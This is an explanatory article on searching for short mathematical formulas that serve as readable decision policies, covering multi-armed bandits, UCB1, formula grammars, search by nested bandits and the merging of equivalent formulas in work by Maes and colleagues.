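# Searching for short formulas as decision policies, and whether people can read them

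## Policies that rank actions, and how a formula can define one

A policy is a rule that determines which action to take in each situation. A thermostat follows one, and so does a doctor who lowers a dose when a patient's blood count drops. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns a policy by trial and error. The result is usually a long list of numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, and people can't tell what the policy will do by reading them.

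A policy can also be written as a short mathematical expression that gives each available action a score. The policy then takes the action with the highest score. A computer can generate many such expressions, test them and keep the best. Francis Maes, Raphael Fonteneau, Louis Wehenkel and Damien Ernst developed this idea at the University of Liège in Belgium in 2011 and 2012. They wanted policies that perform well and that people can read.

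Few researchers have written policies as formulas. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 88 works that put a policy into a readable form. Of these, 27 use decision trees and six use equations.

### A small control problem

In *Optimized look-ahead tree search policies*, Maes, Wehenkel and Ernst compared planning methods on a problem where an object slides along a line and a controller must push it left or right at every step. The problem is small enough to write out in full.

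The state is the information that the policy may use before it decides: here the object's position y and its velocity v. The action a is the push, either −1 (left) or +1 (right). Each step lasts 0.1 units of time and changes the state like this:

- new position = y + 0.1 × v
- new velocity = v + 0.1 × a

After each step the controller receives a reward, a number that measures how good the outcome was. In this problem the reward is 1 minus the square of the object's new position, or zero if that is negative. The controller therefore receives 1 at every step while the object stays at the zero point, and nothing when the object is more than 1 away from it.

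Suppose the object is at rest at y = 0.5. Whichever way the controller pushes, the next position is still 0.5, because a push changes the velocity first and the position only one step later. Both actions earn a reward of 0.75, so a policy based only on the next reward would rank them equally.

The policy should therefore maximise the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. Here each further step multiplies a reward's weight by 0.9, so a reward 20 steps away counts for about 12% of an immediate one. Three pushes to the left from y = 0.5 give rewards of 0.75, 0.76 and 0.78, a discounted sum of about 2.06. Three pushes to the right give 0.75, 0.74 and 0.72, or about 2.00. The gap is small but widens over the next few steps. To compare two policies, researchers average their returns over many starting states.

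### The multi-armed bandit

In the control problem above, the effect of a push is known exactly, but the player in a multi-armed bandit problem starts without such knowledge. The player has a fixed number of coins to put into several slot machines, called arms, one coin at a time. Each arm pays out at random around a fixed average that the player doesn't know. The player can learn which arm pays best only by spending coins, and every coin spent on a poor arm is partly wasted.

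The usual measure of success is regret, the reward lost by not always picking the best option. If two arms pay 0.9 and 0.6 on average, a gambler who plays 100 times and picks the worse arm 20 times has an expected regret of 20 × 0.3 = 6. In general, expected regret is the expected number of plays of each arm times the gap between its average and the best average, summed over all arms.

Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that, under mild assumptions, regret must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of plays. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) start from this result in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. Regret grows much faster under simple rules of thumb. For example, a gambler might play the arm with the best average so far, but pick an arm at random on one play in ten. With the two arms above, the random plays alone add 15 to the regret in every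 thousand plays, even long after the gambler has found the better arm.

How much exploring is worthwhile depends on the horizon, the number of decisions over which a policy is judged. A player with ten coins has little chance to use what the sixth play reveals, while a player with a thousand loses little by using a few dozen to compare the arms. Most of the theory concerns very long horizons. *Meta-Learning of Exploration/Exploitation Strategies* (Maes, Wehenkel and Ernst, 2012) instead assumed that the player knows the horizon in advance, and looked for policies suited to 10, 100 or 1,000 plays.

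### Scoring every action

An index function gives each available action a score that depends on the state, and an index-based policy takes the action with the highest score. If several actions share the highest score, the policy picks one of them at random.

Many reinforcement learning methods estimate the return that would follow from each action, then take the action with the highest estimate. An index function also scores each action, but its scores don't have to estimate anything. Only the order of the scores affects the decision, so a function can define an excellent policy even if its values mean nothing in themselves.

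In *Policy Search in a Space of Simple Closed-form Formulas*, Maes, Fonteneau and colleagues ran their search on the sliding-object problem and obtained the index function (−y − v) × a. When the object is at rest at y = 0.5, the left push scores 0.5 and the right push −0.5, so the policy pushes left, towards the zero point. If the object is at the same place but already moving left at a velocity of −0.8, the left push scores −0.3 and the right push 0.3, so the policy pushes right and slows the object before it overshoots. Because a can only be −1 or +1, the whole policy is to push left when y + v is positive and right when it is negative.

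For bandits, the best-known index function belongs to UCB1, a policy that Auer and colleagues introduced in 2002. UCB stands for upper confidence bound. The policy plays every arm once and from then on gives arm k the score

r_k + √(C ln t / t_k)

where r_k is the average reward from arm k so far, t_k is the number of times the player has played it, t is the total number of plays, and C is a constant, usually 2. The first term favours arms that have paid well. The second is a margin of error: Auer and colleagues chose it so that the arm's true average almost certainly lies below the total. The margin shrinks as an arm collects plays and creeps up for arms that the player neglects.

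Here is the calculation after 100 plays, 80 of them on arm A and 20 on arm B, with C = 2.

| | Average reward | Plays | Margin | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A | 0.70 | 80 | 0.34 | 1.04 |
| Arm B | 0.60 | 20 | 0.68 | 1.28 |

UCB1 plays arm B, although arm A has the higher average reward. Arm B has been played a quarter as often, so its margin is twice as wide. If arm B's average stayed at 0.60, UCB1 would play it 29 times in a row before its margin shrank enough for arm A to rank higher.

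The policy's choice depends heavily on the constant. With C = 0.1, the two scores are 0.78 and 0.75, and the policy plays arm A straight away. Maes and colleagues noted that researchers usually set such constants by hand, on problems similar to the ones they would later test on. In effect, these researchers were already informally fitting the index function to the problem.

### A weighted sum or a short formula

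One can openly fit an index function to a problem by letting a computer choose it from a set of candidates. The Liège group tried two kinds of candidates.

One kind of index is a weighted sum of features, which are quantities computed from the history of plays. A person chooses the features, and learning means finding a good weight for each. Maes, Wehenkel and Ernst (2012), in *Learning to Play K-Armed Bandit Problems*, used features such as the number of draws of an arm, its average reward and the variance of its rewards. The resulting policy is numerically parameterised, meaning that its form is fixed and the learned weights set its behaviour.

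UCB1 with C = 2 can be written as a weighted sum of two features. The first is r_k, with weight 1, and the second is the product of √(ln t) and 1/√t_k, with weight √2. Both are among the sixteen features of the smaller of the two families in the *Meta-Learning* paper, so UCB1 is the member of that family whose other fourteen weights are zero. A numerical optimiser will almost never set that many weights to exactly zero, so the formulas it finds look quite different from UCB1.

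The sliding object shows how different. In the planning paper, a program simulates sequences of pushes and uses a learned score to decide which sequence to extend next. For one setting the learned score was

y × (0.3249 + 1.3368r − 2.9695d) + v × (0.9078 − 0.2566r + 0.4561d)

where y and v are the position and velocity at the end of the sequence, r is the last reward and d is the number of pushes. It worked very well. On the ten starting states used for training, the planner extended 63 sequences per decision and earned a higher average return than any of the rival methods did with more than 500,000.

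With only six weights, the formula can still be partly read. Since r lies between 0 and 1 and d is at least 1, the bracket after y is always negative and the bracket after v is always positive. The score therefore favours sequences that end far to the left with the object moving right. Left and right are interchangeable in this problem, so the weights alone can't explain why this lopsided preference would help. Perhaps the ten randomly drawn starting states were lopsided too.

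The other kind of candidate is the short formula. The search determines the formula's structure, meaning which quantities appear and how they combine. It works within a grammar, which specifies the variables, constants and operators a formula may use and the rules for combining them.

A formula can be drawn as a tree. In the tree for r_k + 2/t_k, the plus sign is at the top and has two branches. The left branch ends in r_k, and the right branch leads to a division sign, which has two branches of its own, ending in 2 and t_k. Formula length is the number of variables, constants and operators in the tree, so this formula has length five. Maes, Wehenkel and Ernst, in *Automatic discovery of ranking formulas for playing with multi-armed bandits*, built a formula of the same shape from the bottom up by taking r_k, a constant and t_k, then dividing the constant by t_k and adding the result to r_k.

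UCB1 with C = 2 has length nine: a plus sign, r_k, a square root, a division, a multiplication, the constant 2, a logarithm, t and t_k. Setting C to 1 removes the constant and the multiplication, leaving seven symbols. The formula for the sliding object has length six, because the minus sign in front of y and the one between y and v count separately.

A small change to the formula can change the decision. For the two arms in the table, r_k + 2/t_k is 0.725 for arm A and 0.70 for arm B, so a policy that uses this formula plays arm A, whereas UCB1 plays arm B.

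### Why the Liège group wanted readable policies

Maes, Fonteneau and colleagues observed that reinforcement learning had trouble leaving the laboratory, and suspected that unreadable policies were part of the cause.

They started from the concern that people who set up a decision problem are often unsure whether they have described the system correctly. An algorithm may come with a strong mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee holds only for the system as described. If the description is wrong, the policy may be bad in ways no one notices. Someone who can read the policy has at least a chance of catching this.

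They also pointed out that posing the problem involves arbitrary choices. In the sliding-object problem, somebody chose a reward of 1 − y² and a factor of 0.9 for shrinking later rewards, but other choices would have been just as defensible. People want a policy with sensible properties, such as braking in time, rather than to maximise that particular sum for its own sake. Such properties are far easier to establish for a formula than for a neural network.

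For ethical or political reasons, people must also be able to understand some decisions, however good the policy is. The group's main example was medicine, and one of its test problems was a simulated course of HIV treatment.

For bandits, Maes and colleagues also had more practical reasons to prefer simple index functions, which need little memory or computing time and are easier to analyse mathematically. Researchers had been inventing index functions by intuition and then testing them. Maes and colleagues automated the search because they believed people were unlikely ever to think of some good formulas.

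Maes and colleagues acknowledged that machine learning had no accepted formal definition of readability, and as a practical substitute they used the length of the shortest formula that leads to the policy. Length is easy to compute, but using it this way assumes that people can follow policies with shorter formulas more easily, which is an empirical question.

### Readable and understood

A formula is readable if a person can use it to work out which action the policy will take. Understanding the policy means being able to say why it does well and where it will fail. Addressing the concern about doubtful models requires this understanding, because a person can work out the next action without knowing whether it is wise.

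The formula for the sliding object is readable, but understanding it also requires working out what y + v means. Ten steps of 0.1 make one unit of time, so y + v is the position the object would reach ten steps from now if nobody pushed it. The policy pushes the object away from the side where it would end up. This partly explains why the policy does well, but it doesn't show whether ten steps is the right distance to look ahead, or what would happen if the pushes were twice as strong.

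People do understand UCB1, but they needed a proof to do so. Auer and colleagues showed that UCB1 plays a worse arm only if at least one of three things is true: the best arm's rewards so far have been unusually low, the worse arm's have been unusually high, or the worse arm has had so few plays that twice its margin still exceeds the gap between the two arms' true averages. The margin is wide enough to make the first two cases very rare. Each play of the worse arm shrinks its margin, so the third case eventually stops occurring. Adding up the cases gives an upper bound on regret that grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays.

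The proof assumes rewards between 0 and 1. If rewards ran from 0 to 100, a margin of 0.34 would be negligible next to the differences between arms, and UCB1 would hardly explore. The proof's upper limit on lost reward is also loose. For two arms with a gap of 0.3, the limit is about 185 after 1,000 plays, while always playing the worse arm would lose 300. After 100 plays, the limit is about 124, but always playing the worse arm would lose only 30, so the limit is useless over a horizon that short.

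Auer and colleagues also tried a variant, UCB1-Tuned, which adjusts the margin to how much each arm's rewards vary. Its formula is longer than UCB1's, but anyone can compute it with a calculator. It did substantially better than UCB1 in essentially all their experiments, but they could not prove any upper bound on its regret. They therefore understood the better-performing policy less well, though they still had a reason for writing its formula, whereas a formula found by computer search comes without one.

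## How a grammar of formulas is built and searched

A search can only find policies that its grammar can express, so the choice of symbols settles a good deal in advance. In 2012 Maes and colleagues used one set of operators and constants for both bandits and control problems, and changed only the variables. In this grammar a formula is one of four things:

- a variable
- one of the constants 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7
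- a unary operator applied to one formula: the square root, the natural logarithm, the absolute value, the opposite (which turns x into −x) or the inverse (which turns x into 1/x)
- a binary operator applied to two formulas: addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, the smaller of the two (min) or the larger of the two (max)

Any formula can become part of a larger one. Some operators could be expressed using the others, but including them makes formulas shorter. For example, the inverse of t_k takes two symbols when written with its own operator, while 1 ÷ t_k takes three.

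The grammar for bandits has four variables: the three that UCB1 uses (r_k, t_k and t) and the standard deviation σ_k of an arm's rewards.

Maes and colleagues chose the five constants so that short formulas could represent as many different numbers as possible. One half takes two symbols (the inverse of 2), the numbers 4, 6, 8, 9 and 10 take three (for example, 2 + 2 or 7 + 1), and one sixth takes four (the inverse of 5 + 1). A policy that needs a precise constant therefore has fewer symbols left for the rest of the formula. The grammar also has no sine or cosine, although two of the six control tasks involve angles.

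### With and without a look ahead

On control problems, Maes and colleagues ran each search with two sets of variables. In the lookahead-free setting, a formula may use only the current state and the action. For the sliding object, these are the position y, the velocity v and the push a. The formula has to include the action, because a formula like y + v gives both pushes the same score and the policy then picks between them at random.

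In the one-step lookahead setting, a formula may also use the reward and next state that each action would produce. For the sliding object, these are the reward r, the next position y′ and the next velocity v′. Before each decision, a program tries both pushes in a simulator and puts the results into the formula.

With the formula −|y′ + v′| and the object at rest at y = 0.5, a left push leads to y′ = 0.5 and v′ = −0.1, which scores −0.4. A right push leads to v′ = 0.1 and scores −0.6, so the policy pushes left. The action doesn't appear in this formula, but it affects the score through the next velocity.

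With lookahead, the policy needs the simulator every time it acts, and in a partly random system the simulator returns only one of several possible outcomes. Anyone who wants to predict the policy's choice by hand must first work out the next state. This is quick for the sliding object but infeasible for a simulated course of HIV treatment.

### How many formulas there are

The number of formulas of each length follows from the shape of their trees. Let a be the number of variables and constants, and N(L) the number of formulas with exactly L symbols. A one-symbol formula is a variable or a constant, so N(1) = a.

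Every longer formula has an operator at the top of its tree. If the operator is unary, there are five choices for it, and the rest is a formula of length L − 1. If it is binary, there are six choices, and its two branches share the remaining L − 1 symbols between them. This gives

N(L) = 5 × N(L − 1) + 6 × (the sum of N(i) × N(j) over all i and j with i + j = L − 1)

The bandit grammar has four variables and five constants, so a = 9. There are 5 × 9 = 45 formulas of length two. At length three, 5 × 45 = 225 formulas have a unary operator at the top and 6 × 9 × 9 = 486 have a binary one, for a total of 711.

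| Length | Formulas of this length | Formulas up to this length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 45 | 54 |
| 3 | 711 | 765 |
| 4 | 8,415 | 9,180 |
| 5 | 131,013 | 140,193 |
| 6 | 1,947,825 | 2,088,018 |
| 7 | 31,465,755 | 33,553,773 |

Maes and colleagues searched the bandit grammar up to length seven and counted about 33.5 million formulas, which matches the total in the table. They counted r_k + t_k and t_k + r_k as different formulas and included formulas that divide by zero. They then discarded invalid formulas and merged those that led to the same policy, which left 99,020 candidates.

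UCB1 with C = 1 just fit within the search's length limit, but the usual version, with C = 2, was two symbols too long. A limit of nine symbols would have included it, but would have increased the number of formulas to about 9.1 billion.

The same calculation gives the number of formulas for the six control tasks, where Maes and colleagues considered lengths up to six. Each task uses its own variables plus the five constants.

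| Task | Variables, lookahead-free | Variables, one-step lookahead | Formulas up to length six, lookahead-free | Formulas up to length six, one-step lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding object | 3 | 6 | 1,533,456 | 3,562,614 |
| Left or Right | 2 | 4 | 1,085,742 | 2,088,018 |
| Car on the Hill | 3 | 6 | 1,533,456 | 3,562,614 |
| Acrobot swing-up | 5 | 10 | 2,760,660 | 8,288,190 |
| Bicycle balancing | 7 | 13 | 4,505,112 | 13,740,516 |
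| HIV treatment | 8 | 15 | 5,559,386 | 18,452,520 |

Adding variables increases the number of possible formulas less than allowing longer formulas does. Going from four variables to fifteen multiplies the number of formulas up to length six by about nine, while allowing a seventh symbol in the bandit grammar multiplies it by sixteen.

### Growing a formula step by step

The Liège group first grew formulas one step at a time instead of listing them all. In 2011 Maes and colleagues allowed any real number as a constant, which makes the set of formulas infinite, so they could not all be listed. The grammar had the same bandit variables and the same six binary operators, but only three unary operators: the logarithm, the square root and the inverse.

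The program keeps a list of formulas, which is empty at the start. Each step adds one formula to the list. It can be a constant, a variable, a unary operator applied to a formula already on the list, or a binary operator applied to two of them. The newest formula is the candidate policy, and the older ones are parts for building it. The search then runs in rounds:

1. Starting from the current list, the program tries every possible sequence of up to d further steps. The number d is called the depth.
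2. After every step it measures the average regret of the newest formula in simulated games.
3. It picks the sequence that reached the lowest regret, but adds only the first step of that sequence to the list.
4. It starts the next round from the longer list. When a round brings no improvement, it stops and returns the best formula from the round before.

A chess player who thinks three moves ahead, makes one move and then thinks again is doing much the same thing.

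At depth one the search always ended with r_k, the policy that plays the arm with the best average so far. To get from there to r_k + 1/t_k, the program would have to add t_k to the list. On its own, t_k is a terrible policy because it keeps playing whichever arm the player has played most, so a search that looks only one step ahead never gets beyond this step. A search at depth three can. When Maes and colleagues searched for one formula to suit twelve bandit problems, the program had reached r_k + 1/t_k, which takes four steps to build, after two rounds and r_k + C/t_k, which takes five, after three.

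The search is difficult because there are so many sequences. The program has 5 possible steps from an empty list, 14 when the list holds one formula, 29 when it holds two, 50 when it holds three and 77 when it holds four. At depth three, that makes about 2,100 sequences in the first round, 20,700 in the second and 113,000 in the third. Many of them lead to formulas the program has already tested, so it stores earlier results to skip those.

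On a 1.9 GHz processor, a search took about ten seconds at depth one, a few minutes at depth two, and weeks at depth three. When Maes and colleagues ran the search separately on each of the twelve problems, the third round failed to finish within ten days on six of them. They called their procedure rather naive, but it found several new policies.

### Fitting the constants

The search spent much of this time tuning constants. It had to find a good value for C before it could evaluate a formula such as r_k + C/t_k.

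Maes and colleagues chose C with an estimation-of-distribution algorithm, which draws many values at random, keeps the best ones and then draws new values close to those. Many other optimisation methods nudge a number in whichever direction improves the result. They work poorly here because a tiny change in C may make no difference, or it may change which arm the policy plays on the fifth turn and with it the rest of the game.

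For a single constant, the program starts with a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It draws twelve values from it, measures the regret of the formula with each value, and keeps the best three. Suppose these are 0.4, 0.7 and 1.3. Their mean is 0.8 and their standard deviation is about 0.37, so the program draws the next twelve values from a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation. The curve usually moves towards good values and narrows. After five rounds without improvement, the program stops and returns the best value it has tried.

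For a formula with one constant, the program tries at least 72 values, even if no round improves on the first. Maes and colleagues estimated each regret from 1,000 simulated games per problem, so judging such a formula took at least 72,000 games for each one. For a formula with two constants, the program draws 24 pairs in each round and keeps six. It fits a separate bell curve to each constant, so it cannot represent a link between them, for example that one should be large only when the other is small.

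Maes and colleagues used the same algorithm to train their numerically parameterised policies, with a separate bell curve for each learned weight. For the family with 16 weights, they drew 128 sets of weights per round, kept the best quarter, and ran 100 rounds. A larger family with 81 weights needed 648 sets per round.

### Formulas as slot machines

The 2012 grammar allows only five constants and limits the length of formulas, so it produces a finite set and leaves no constants to fit. A program can list the formulas, and the remaining task is to find the best of the 99,020 candidates.

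Testing every candidate formula thoroughly would spend most games on formulas that are plainly bad after the first few. Maes and colleagues used 100 training problems, each with two arms whose reward probabilities they drew at random. To measure a policy carefully, they played 100 games on each problem, or 10,000 in all. Doing this for every candidate would take about 990 million games.

Maes and colleagues treated the choice of which formula to test next as another multi-armed bandit problem. Each formula is an arm of this outer bandit, and pulling the arm means running one episode, a complete game, with that formula as the policy. The reward is the negative of the game's regret, so lower regret gives a higher reward. They used UCB1-Tuned, an existing bandit policy, to choose each pull. After ten million pulls, the search returned the formula with the best average reward.

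The search nests one bandit problem inside another. In the inner problem, a formula allocates, for example, 100 pulls between two arms. In the outer problem, the arms are 99,020 candidate formulas, and UCB1-Tuned allocates ten million pulls among them. Each outer pull runs one complete inner problem with the selected formula.

The search tested all formulas on the training problems in the same order, so two formulas with the same number of trials had been tested on the same problems. Only the random payouts differed between their trials.

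The method saves time because most formulas are bad by a wide margin. A formula that loses far more than the leaders in each of its first few games is very unlikely to be the best, and UCB1-Tuned soon stops choosing it. This leaves more games for the formulas still in contention, which need them to be told apart.

Maes and colleagues estimated that this made the search 100 to 1,000 times faster than testing every formula fully. They didn't publish a timed comparison, but the number of games played supports the lower end of that range. Ten million games across 99,020 formulas is about 101 games per formula, compared with 10,000 for a full test.

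The outer bandit is a pure exploration problem, meaning that only the quality of the formula chosen at the end matters. A gambler, by contrast, also cares about the money lost on poor arms along the way. Maes and colleagues relied on earlier results showing that policies like UCB1 also do well at pure exploration.

### A discovered formula runs the next search

For control problems, Maes and colleagues replaced UCB1-Tuned with a formula that their own 2011 search had found. After one trial of every candidate, the program always tried the formula with the highest value of

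average return + 2/n

where n is the number of trials the formula has had so far. This is r_k + C/t_k with C = 2. A trial here means starting the system in a random state and letting the formula control it. The search ran for one million trials when the limit on length was five and for ten million when it was six.

A formula stops getting trials once its bonus, 2/n, is smaller than the gap between its average and the leader's, which happens after about 2/gap trials. On the sliding-object problem, random pushing earns an average return of about 3.88 and the best formulas earn about 5.64, so a formula no better than random pushing would stop getting trials after about two. One that trails by 0.1 would get around 20 trials, and one that trails by 0.01 around 200.

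This assumes that the first few returns are typical, and they may not be. Some of the random starting states put the object at the edge, already moving away fast. Even a perfect policy then needs about 40 steps to bring it back, by which time discounting has shrunk the rewards to almost nothing. A good formula that gets such a start on its first trial has an index of about 2, far below the leaders, and the search never returns to it because the 2/n term stays the same until the formula is tried again. UCB1 would eventually retry the formula because its margin grows between trials.

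The search may well have lost some good formulas this way. The loss probably mattered little on the sliding object, where many formulas do about equally well. In a run with 12,214 candidates, the eventual winner began to stand out after about 100,000 trials, an average of roughly eight per candidate.

A more awkward problem is that the returns differ enormously in scale between tasks. Maes and colleagues used the constant 2 for all six tasks, reported almost no tuning, and mentioned no rescaling of returns. In the HIV task, returns run into the billions, so a bonus of at most 2 has no effect and the program keeps trying whichever formula is ahead.

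On the acrobot, a two-part pendulum that the policy must swing upright, the best formula had a return of about 0.016. A formula with zero return would stay in contention for over 120 trials, but the largest acrobot search had only about 18 trials per candidate. Unless Maes and colleagues rescaled the returns, that search must have spread its trials almost evenly, and the outer bandit would have saved very few trials.

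### Running times

For bandits with a horizon of 100 plays, the whole formula search took 22 minutes on a single processor core, while training the sixteen-weight policy took one hour on ten cores. With 1,000 plays, the search took just under three hours on one core, and the training took ten hours on ten cores. The formula search used about one-thirtieth as many core-hours as the training.

Most of that gap, though, arose because Maes and colleagues cautiously ran the estimation-of-distribution algorithm far longer than it needed. A tenth of the time already gave weights that were close to the best. Compared with that shorter run, the formula search was only about three times faster, which is still surprising for a method that starts from 33.5 million formulas.

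Searches on control problems took longer. With one-step lookahead, the sliding-object search took about an hour for formulas of length five and 14 hours for length six. The slowest search, for bicycle balancing with lookahead at length six, took about 17 days. It had 1.2 million candidates, the most of any search, and a single trial could last 50,000 steps.

### Where the method works and where it runs out

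The outer bandit can search any finite list of candidates with noisy scores. Castronovo (2012), in *Learning for exploration/exploitation in reinforcement learning*, applied it to formulas that decide when a reinforcement learning program should explore.

*Monte Carlo Search Algorithm Discovery for One Player Games* (Maes, Lupien St-Pierre and Ernst, 2012) searched over whole algorithms for solving puzzles such as Sudoku. The grammar combined five building blocks, including "simulate at random" and "repeat", into 3,155 different algorithms. The search ran each one 100 times on average.

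Maes and colleagues also explained why they preferred the outer bandit to genetic programming, which breeds new candidates from the best existing ones. Most genetic programming methods are designed for candidates that score roughly the same each time, whereas bandit policies are designed for noisy scores. The bandit method also has only one constant to set, and it can give its best answer so far at any time. However, it needs a full list of candidates before the search starts, so it only works for small formulas or shallow algorithms, while genetic programming can build large ones.

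Allowing longer formulas adds candidates as well as computing time. Maes and colleagues found that a set of candidates could be too large for the training problems, because with enough formulas, some will do well on 100 problems by luck and then do worse on new ones. They therefore tested the winners on another 10,000 problems that the search had not used.

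## Removing formulas that lead to the same policy

The greedy policy for bandits always plays the arm with the best average reward so far. The formula r_k defines this policy, but so do r_k × 2, r_k × r_k and √r_k. These all increase with r_k, so they rank the arms in the same order, and an index-based policy uses only that order. Any other increasing function of r_k would define the same policy.

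Some duplicates are harder to spot. The formula min(r_k, 1) defines the greedy policy because r_k, the average reward of arm k, never exceeds 1. The formula r_k + t does too, because t, the total number of plays, adds the same amount to every arm's score. Of the 765 formulas with up to three symbols in the 2012 bandit grammar, more than 60 define the greedy policy.

On control problems, the most common duplicate is the random policy. The lookahead-free grammar for the sliding object has 106,856 formulas with up to five symbols, and 78,967 of them don't contain the push a. These formulas give both pushes the same score, so all the valid ones lead to the random policy.

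Maes and colleagues sorted the formulas into equivalence classes, sets of formulas that all lead to the same policy, and tested one formula from each class. Otherwise, their program would have spent most of its time testing policies it had already measured.

### The complexity of a policy

Duplicates also make formula length a poor measure of how complicated a policy is. The formula √(r_k × 7) + t has six symbols, but it produces the greedy policy, which can be written with one. Maes and colleagues therefore defined a policy's complexity as the length of its shortest formula, so the greedy policy has complexity one.

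The definition adapts Kolmogorov complexity, which measures an object by the length of its shortest description in a fixed language. Here the language is the grammar, so a policy's complexity depends on it. For example, the policy that pushes the sliding object against the sign of y + v has complexity six if formulas may use only y, v and a. If they may also use the next velocity v′, five symbols are enough, because −|y + v′| leads to the same policy.

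A policy can also have several shortest formulas. For example, |y + v − a| and (−y − v) × a each have six symbols and lead to the same policy. With the object at rest at y = 0.5, |y + v − a| is 1.5 for the left push and 0.5 for the right push, so the policy pushes left. The two formulas look quite different and have different values almost everywhere, but they always rank the two pushes in the same order. Both fit the definition equally well, so the reader sees whichever one the program happens to keep.

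### Why exact equivalence is hard to decide

Two formulas are equivalent if, in every situation that can occur, they give the highest score to the same action or actions. To prove this for millions of pairs, a program would have to recognise reordered and regrouped terms, the special rules of each operator, and any increasing function applied to a whole formula. Maes and colleagues thought this would require advanced static analysis (reasoning about a formula without running it) and would be very difficult to implement.

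Even checking whether two arithmetic expressions always have the same value is hard. *Symbolic regression by uniform random global search* (2019) describes the problem as NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it quickly in every case, and uses a standard algebra program that catches many duplicates. Two formulas can also lead to the same policy without having equal values, because only the ranking of the actions matters. For example, |y + v − a| and (−y − v) × a give the same ranking when a can only be −1 or +1, but no rule of algebra turns one into the other.

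If the number of possible situations is finite, a program can check every formula in all of them. This would be practical for a game with two arms, ten plays and rewards of 0 or 1, which has 606 situations in which the policy must choose, counting each combination of wins and losses on the two arms. With 100 plays there are about 4.4 million situations, far too many to check for 33.5 million formulas. In control problems, positions and velocities vary continuously, so no complete list of situations exists. Maes and colleagues used approximate tests instead, a different one in each of three papers.

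### Rewriting rules and a cache

In the 2011 search, Maes and colleagues stored earlier results in a cache, so that the program could skip formulas it had already tested. Before looking up a formula, the program rewrote it into a standard form. It applied the following rules again and again until nothing changed:

- put the two parts of a sum, product, minimum or maximum in a fixed order
- replace 1 × x and x ÷ 1 with x
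- replace x ÷ x with 1, and x − x with 0
- replace 1 ÷ x with the inverse of x, and the inverse of the inverse of x with x
- replace x × (inverse of y) with x ÷ y, and x ÷ (inverse of y) with x × y

For example, if the program builds "inverse of t_k, times r_k", the ordering rule can put r_k first, and the last rule then turns the product into r_k ÷ t_k. If that formula is already in the cache, the program reuses its regret and plays no new games.

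These rules keep a formula's value the same, apart from exceptions such as x ÷ x when x is zero, so they almost never merge two different policies. But they miss many duplicates. They include no rule for regrouping a sum of three terms, and Maes and colleagues suggested adding factorisation and better simplification of divisions.

More importantly, the rules compare values when only the ranking matters, so they treat r_k, √r_k and r_k + C as different. Keeping r_k + C is especially wasteful because the program ran its full search for the best C, even though every value of C gives the greedy policy.

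### Comparing how formulas order random points

For the 2012 bandit search, Maes and colleagues replaced algebra with a numerical test:

1. The program lists every formula up to length seven.
2. It draws 1,024 random points. Each point is an imaginary arm with its own values of r_k, σ_k, t_k and t.
3. It computes each formula at all the points, and discards formulas that are invalid, for example because they divide by zero.
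4. It puts two formulas in the same class if they rank all the points in the same order.
5. It keeps one of the shortest formulas from each class.

Three points are enough to show the idea.

| | r_k | t_k | r_k × r_k | r_k + 2/t_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | 0.70 | 80 | 0.49 | 0.725 |
| Point 2 | 0.60 | 20 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Point 3 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.90 |

The formulas r_k and r_k × r_k both rank the points 1, 2, 3, so they go into the same class. r_k + 2/t_k ranks them 3, 1, 2, so it goes into a different class. The test works without special rules for squares or square roots, because applying an increasing function never changes the order.

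Of the 33.5 million formulas, about 9.5 million were invalid. The other 24 million fell into 99,020 classes, an average of about 240 formulas per class. The outer bandit therefore had to search a list about 340 times shorter than the original. This reduction was larger than the one or two orders of magnitude (a factor of 10 to 100) that Maes and colleagues described as typical of merging.

The test still leaves duplicates because it compares points that could never occur in the same decision. Suppose one point has r_k = 0.9 and t = 10, and another has r_k = 0.2 and t = 50. The formula r_k ranks the first point higher, while r_k + t gives 10.9 and 50.2 and ranks the second higher, so the test puts the formulas in different classes. But in a real game, both arms have the same t at each choice, so the two formulas always pick the same arm.

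The same thing happens with r_k − t, r_k × t and r_k ÷ t, so the greedy policy alone appears in at least five classes. Many other policies with formulas of up to five symbols will have similar copies, since adding t takes only two more symbols. Maes and colleagues could have avoided this by drawing one value of t for each group of imaginary arms and comparing arms only within a group.

The standard deviation σ_k also produces duplicate formulas. In the training problems every reward was 0 or 1, and for such rewards the ordinary standard deviation is √(r_k × (1 − r_k)), so r_k determines it completely. The formula max(r_k, σ_k) then equals σ_k when r_k is below one half and r_k when it is above. It always increases with r_k, so it also defines the greedy policy. The test couldn't detect this because it drew σ_k at random like any other variable. With other kinds of reward, max(r_k, σ_k) and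 r_k can pick different arms, so whether they are duplicates depends on the problems the policy will be used on.

Leftover copies slow the search by taking trials that could have gone to distinct policies, but they don't make it miss anything. They matter more when interpreting the results. Maes and colleagues reported about 50 different formula policies that beat the published ones over 100 plays, and about 80 over 1,000 plays. These counts are of classes, so the number of distinct policies may be smaller.

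This test is unlikely to make the opposite error of merging two formulas that lead to different policies. If two formulas rank 1% of random pairs of points differently, the chance that they agree on all 512 separate pairs made from the 1,024 points is 0.99^512, or about 0.6%. The test also compares every other pairing of the points, so the true chance of merging them is even lower. The error is more likely for formulas that disagree only in a small part of the range, such as when an arm has had one or two plays.

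### Comparing actions at sampled states

For the control tasks, Maes and colleagues compared the formulas' decisions directly. Their program draws 100 random states from a fixed range and records which action each formula picks in each state. In the one-step lookahead setting, it first simulates the reward and next state for every action. The program puts formulas that make the same 100 decisions into one class and again keeps one of the shortest from each class.

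This test correctly handles terms that are the same for every action. Adding y to a formula for the sliding object raises the scores of both pushes equally and leaves the decision unchanged, so the test puts both versions in the same class. It puts all formulas without an action-dependent variable in the class of the random policy.

For the sliding object with formulas of up to five symbols, the test reduced 106,856 formulas to 907 classes. With one-step lookahead, it reduced 224,939 formulas to 12,214 classes.

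| Task | Classes, lookahead-free | Reduction | Classes, one-step lookahead | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding object | 8,419 | 182-fold | 130,032 | 27-fold |
| Left or Right | 3,636 | 299-fold | 31,198 | 67-fold |
| Car on the Hill | 10,626 | 144-fold | 136,026 | 26-fold |
| Acrobot swing-up | 36,240 | 76-fold | 548,238 | 15-fold |
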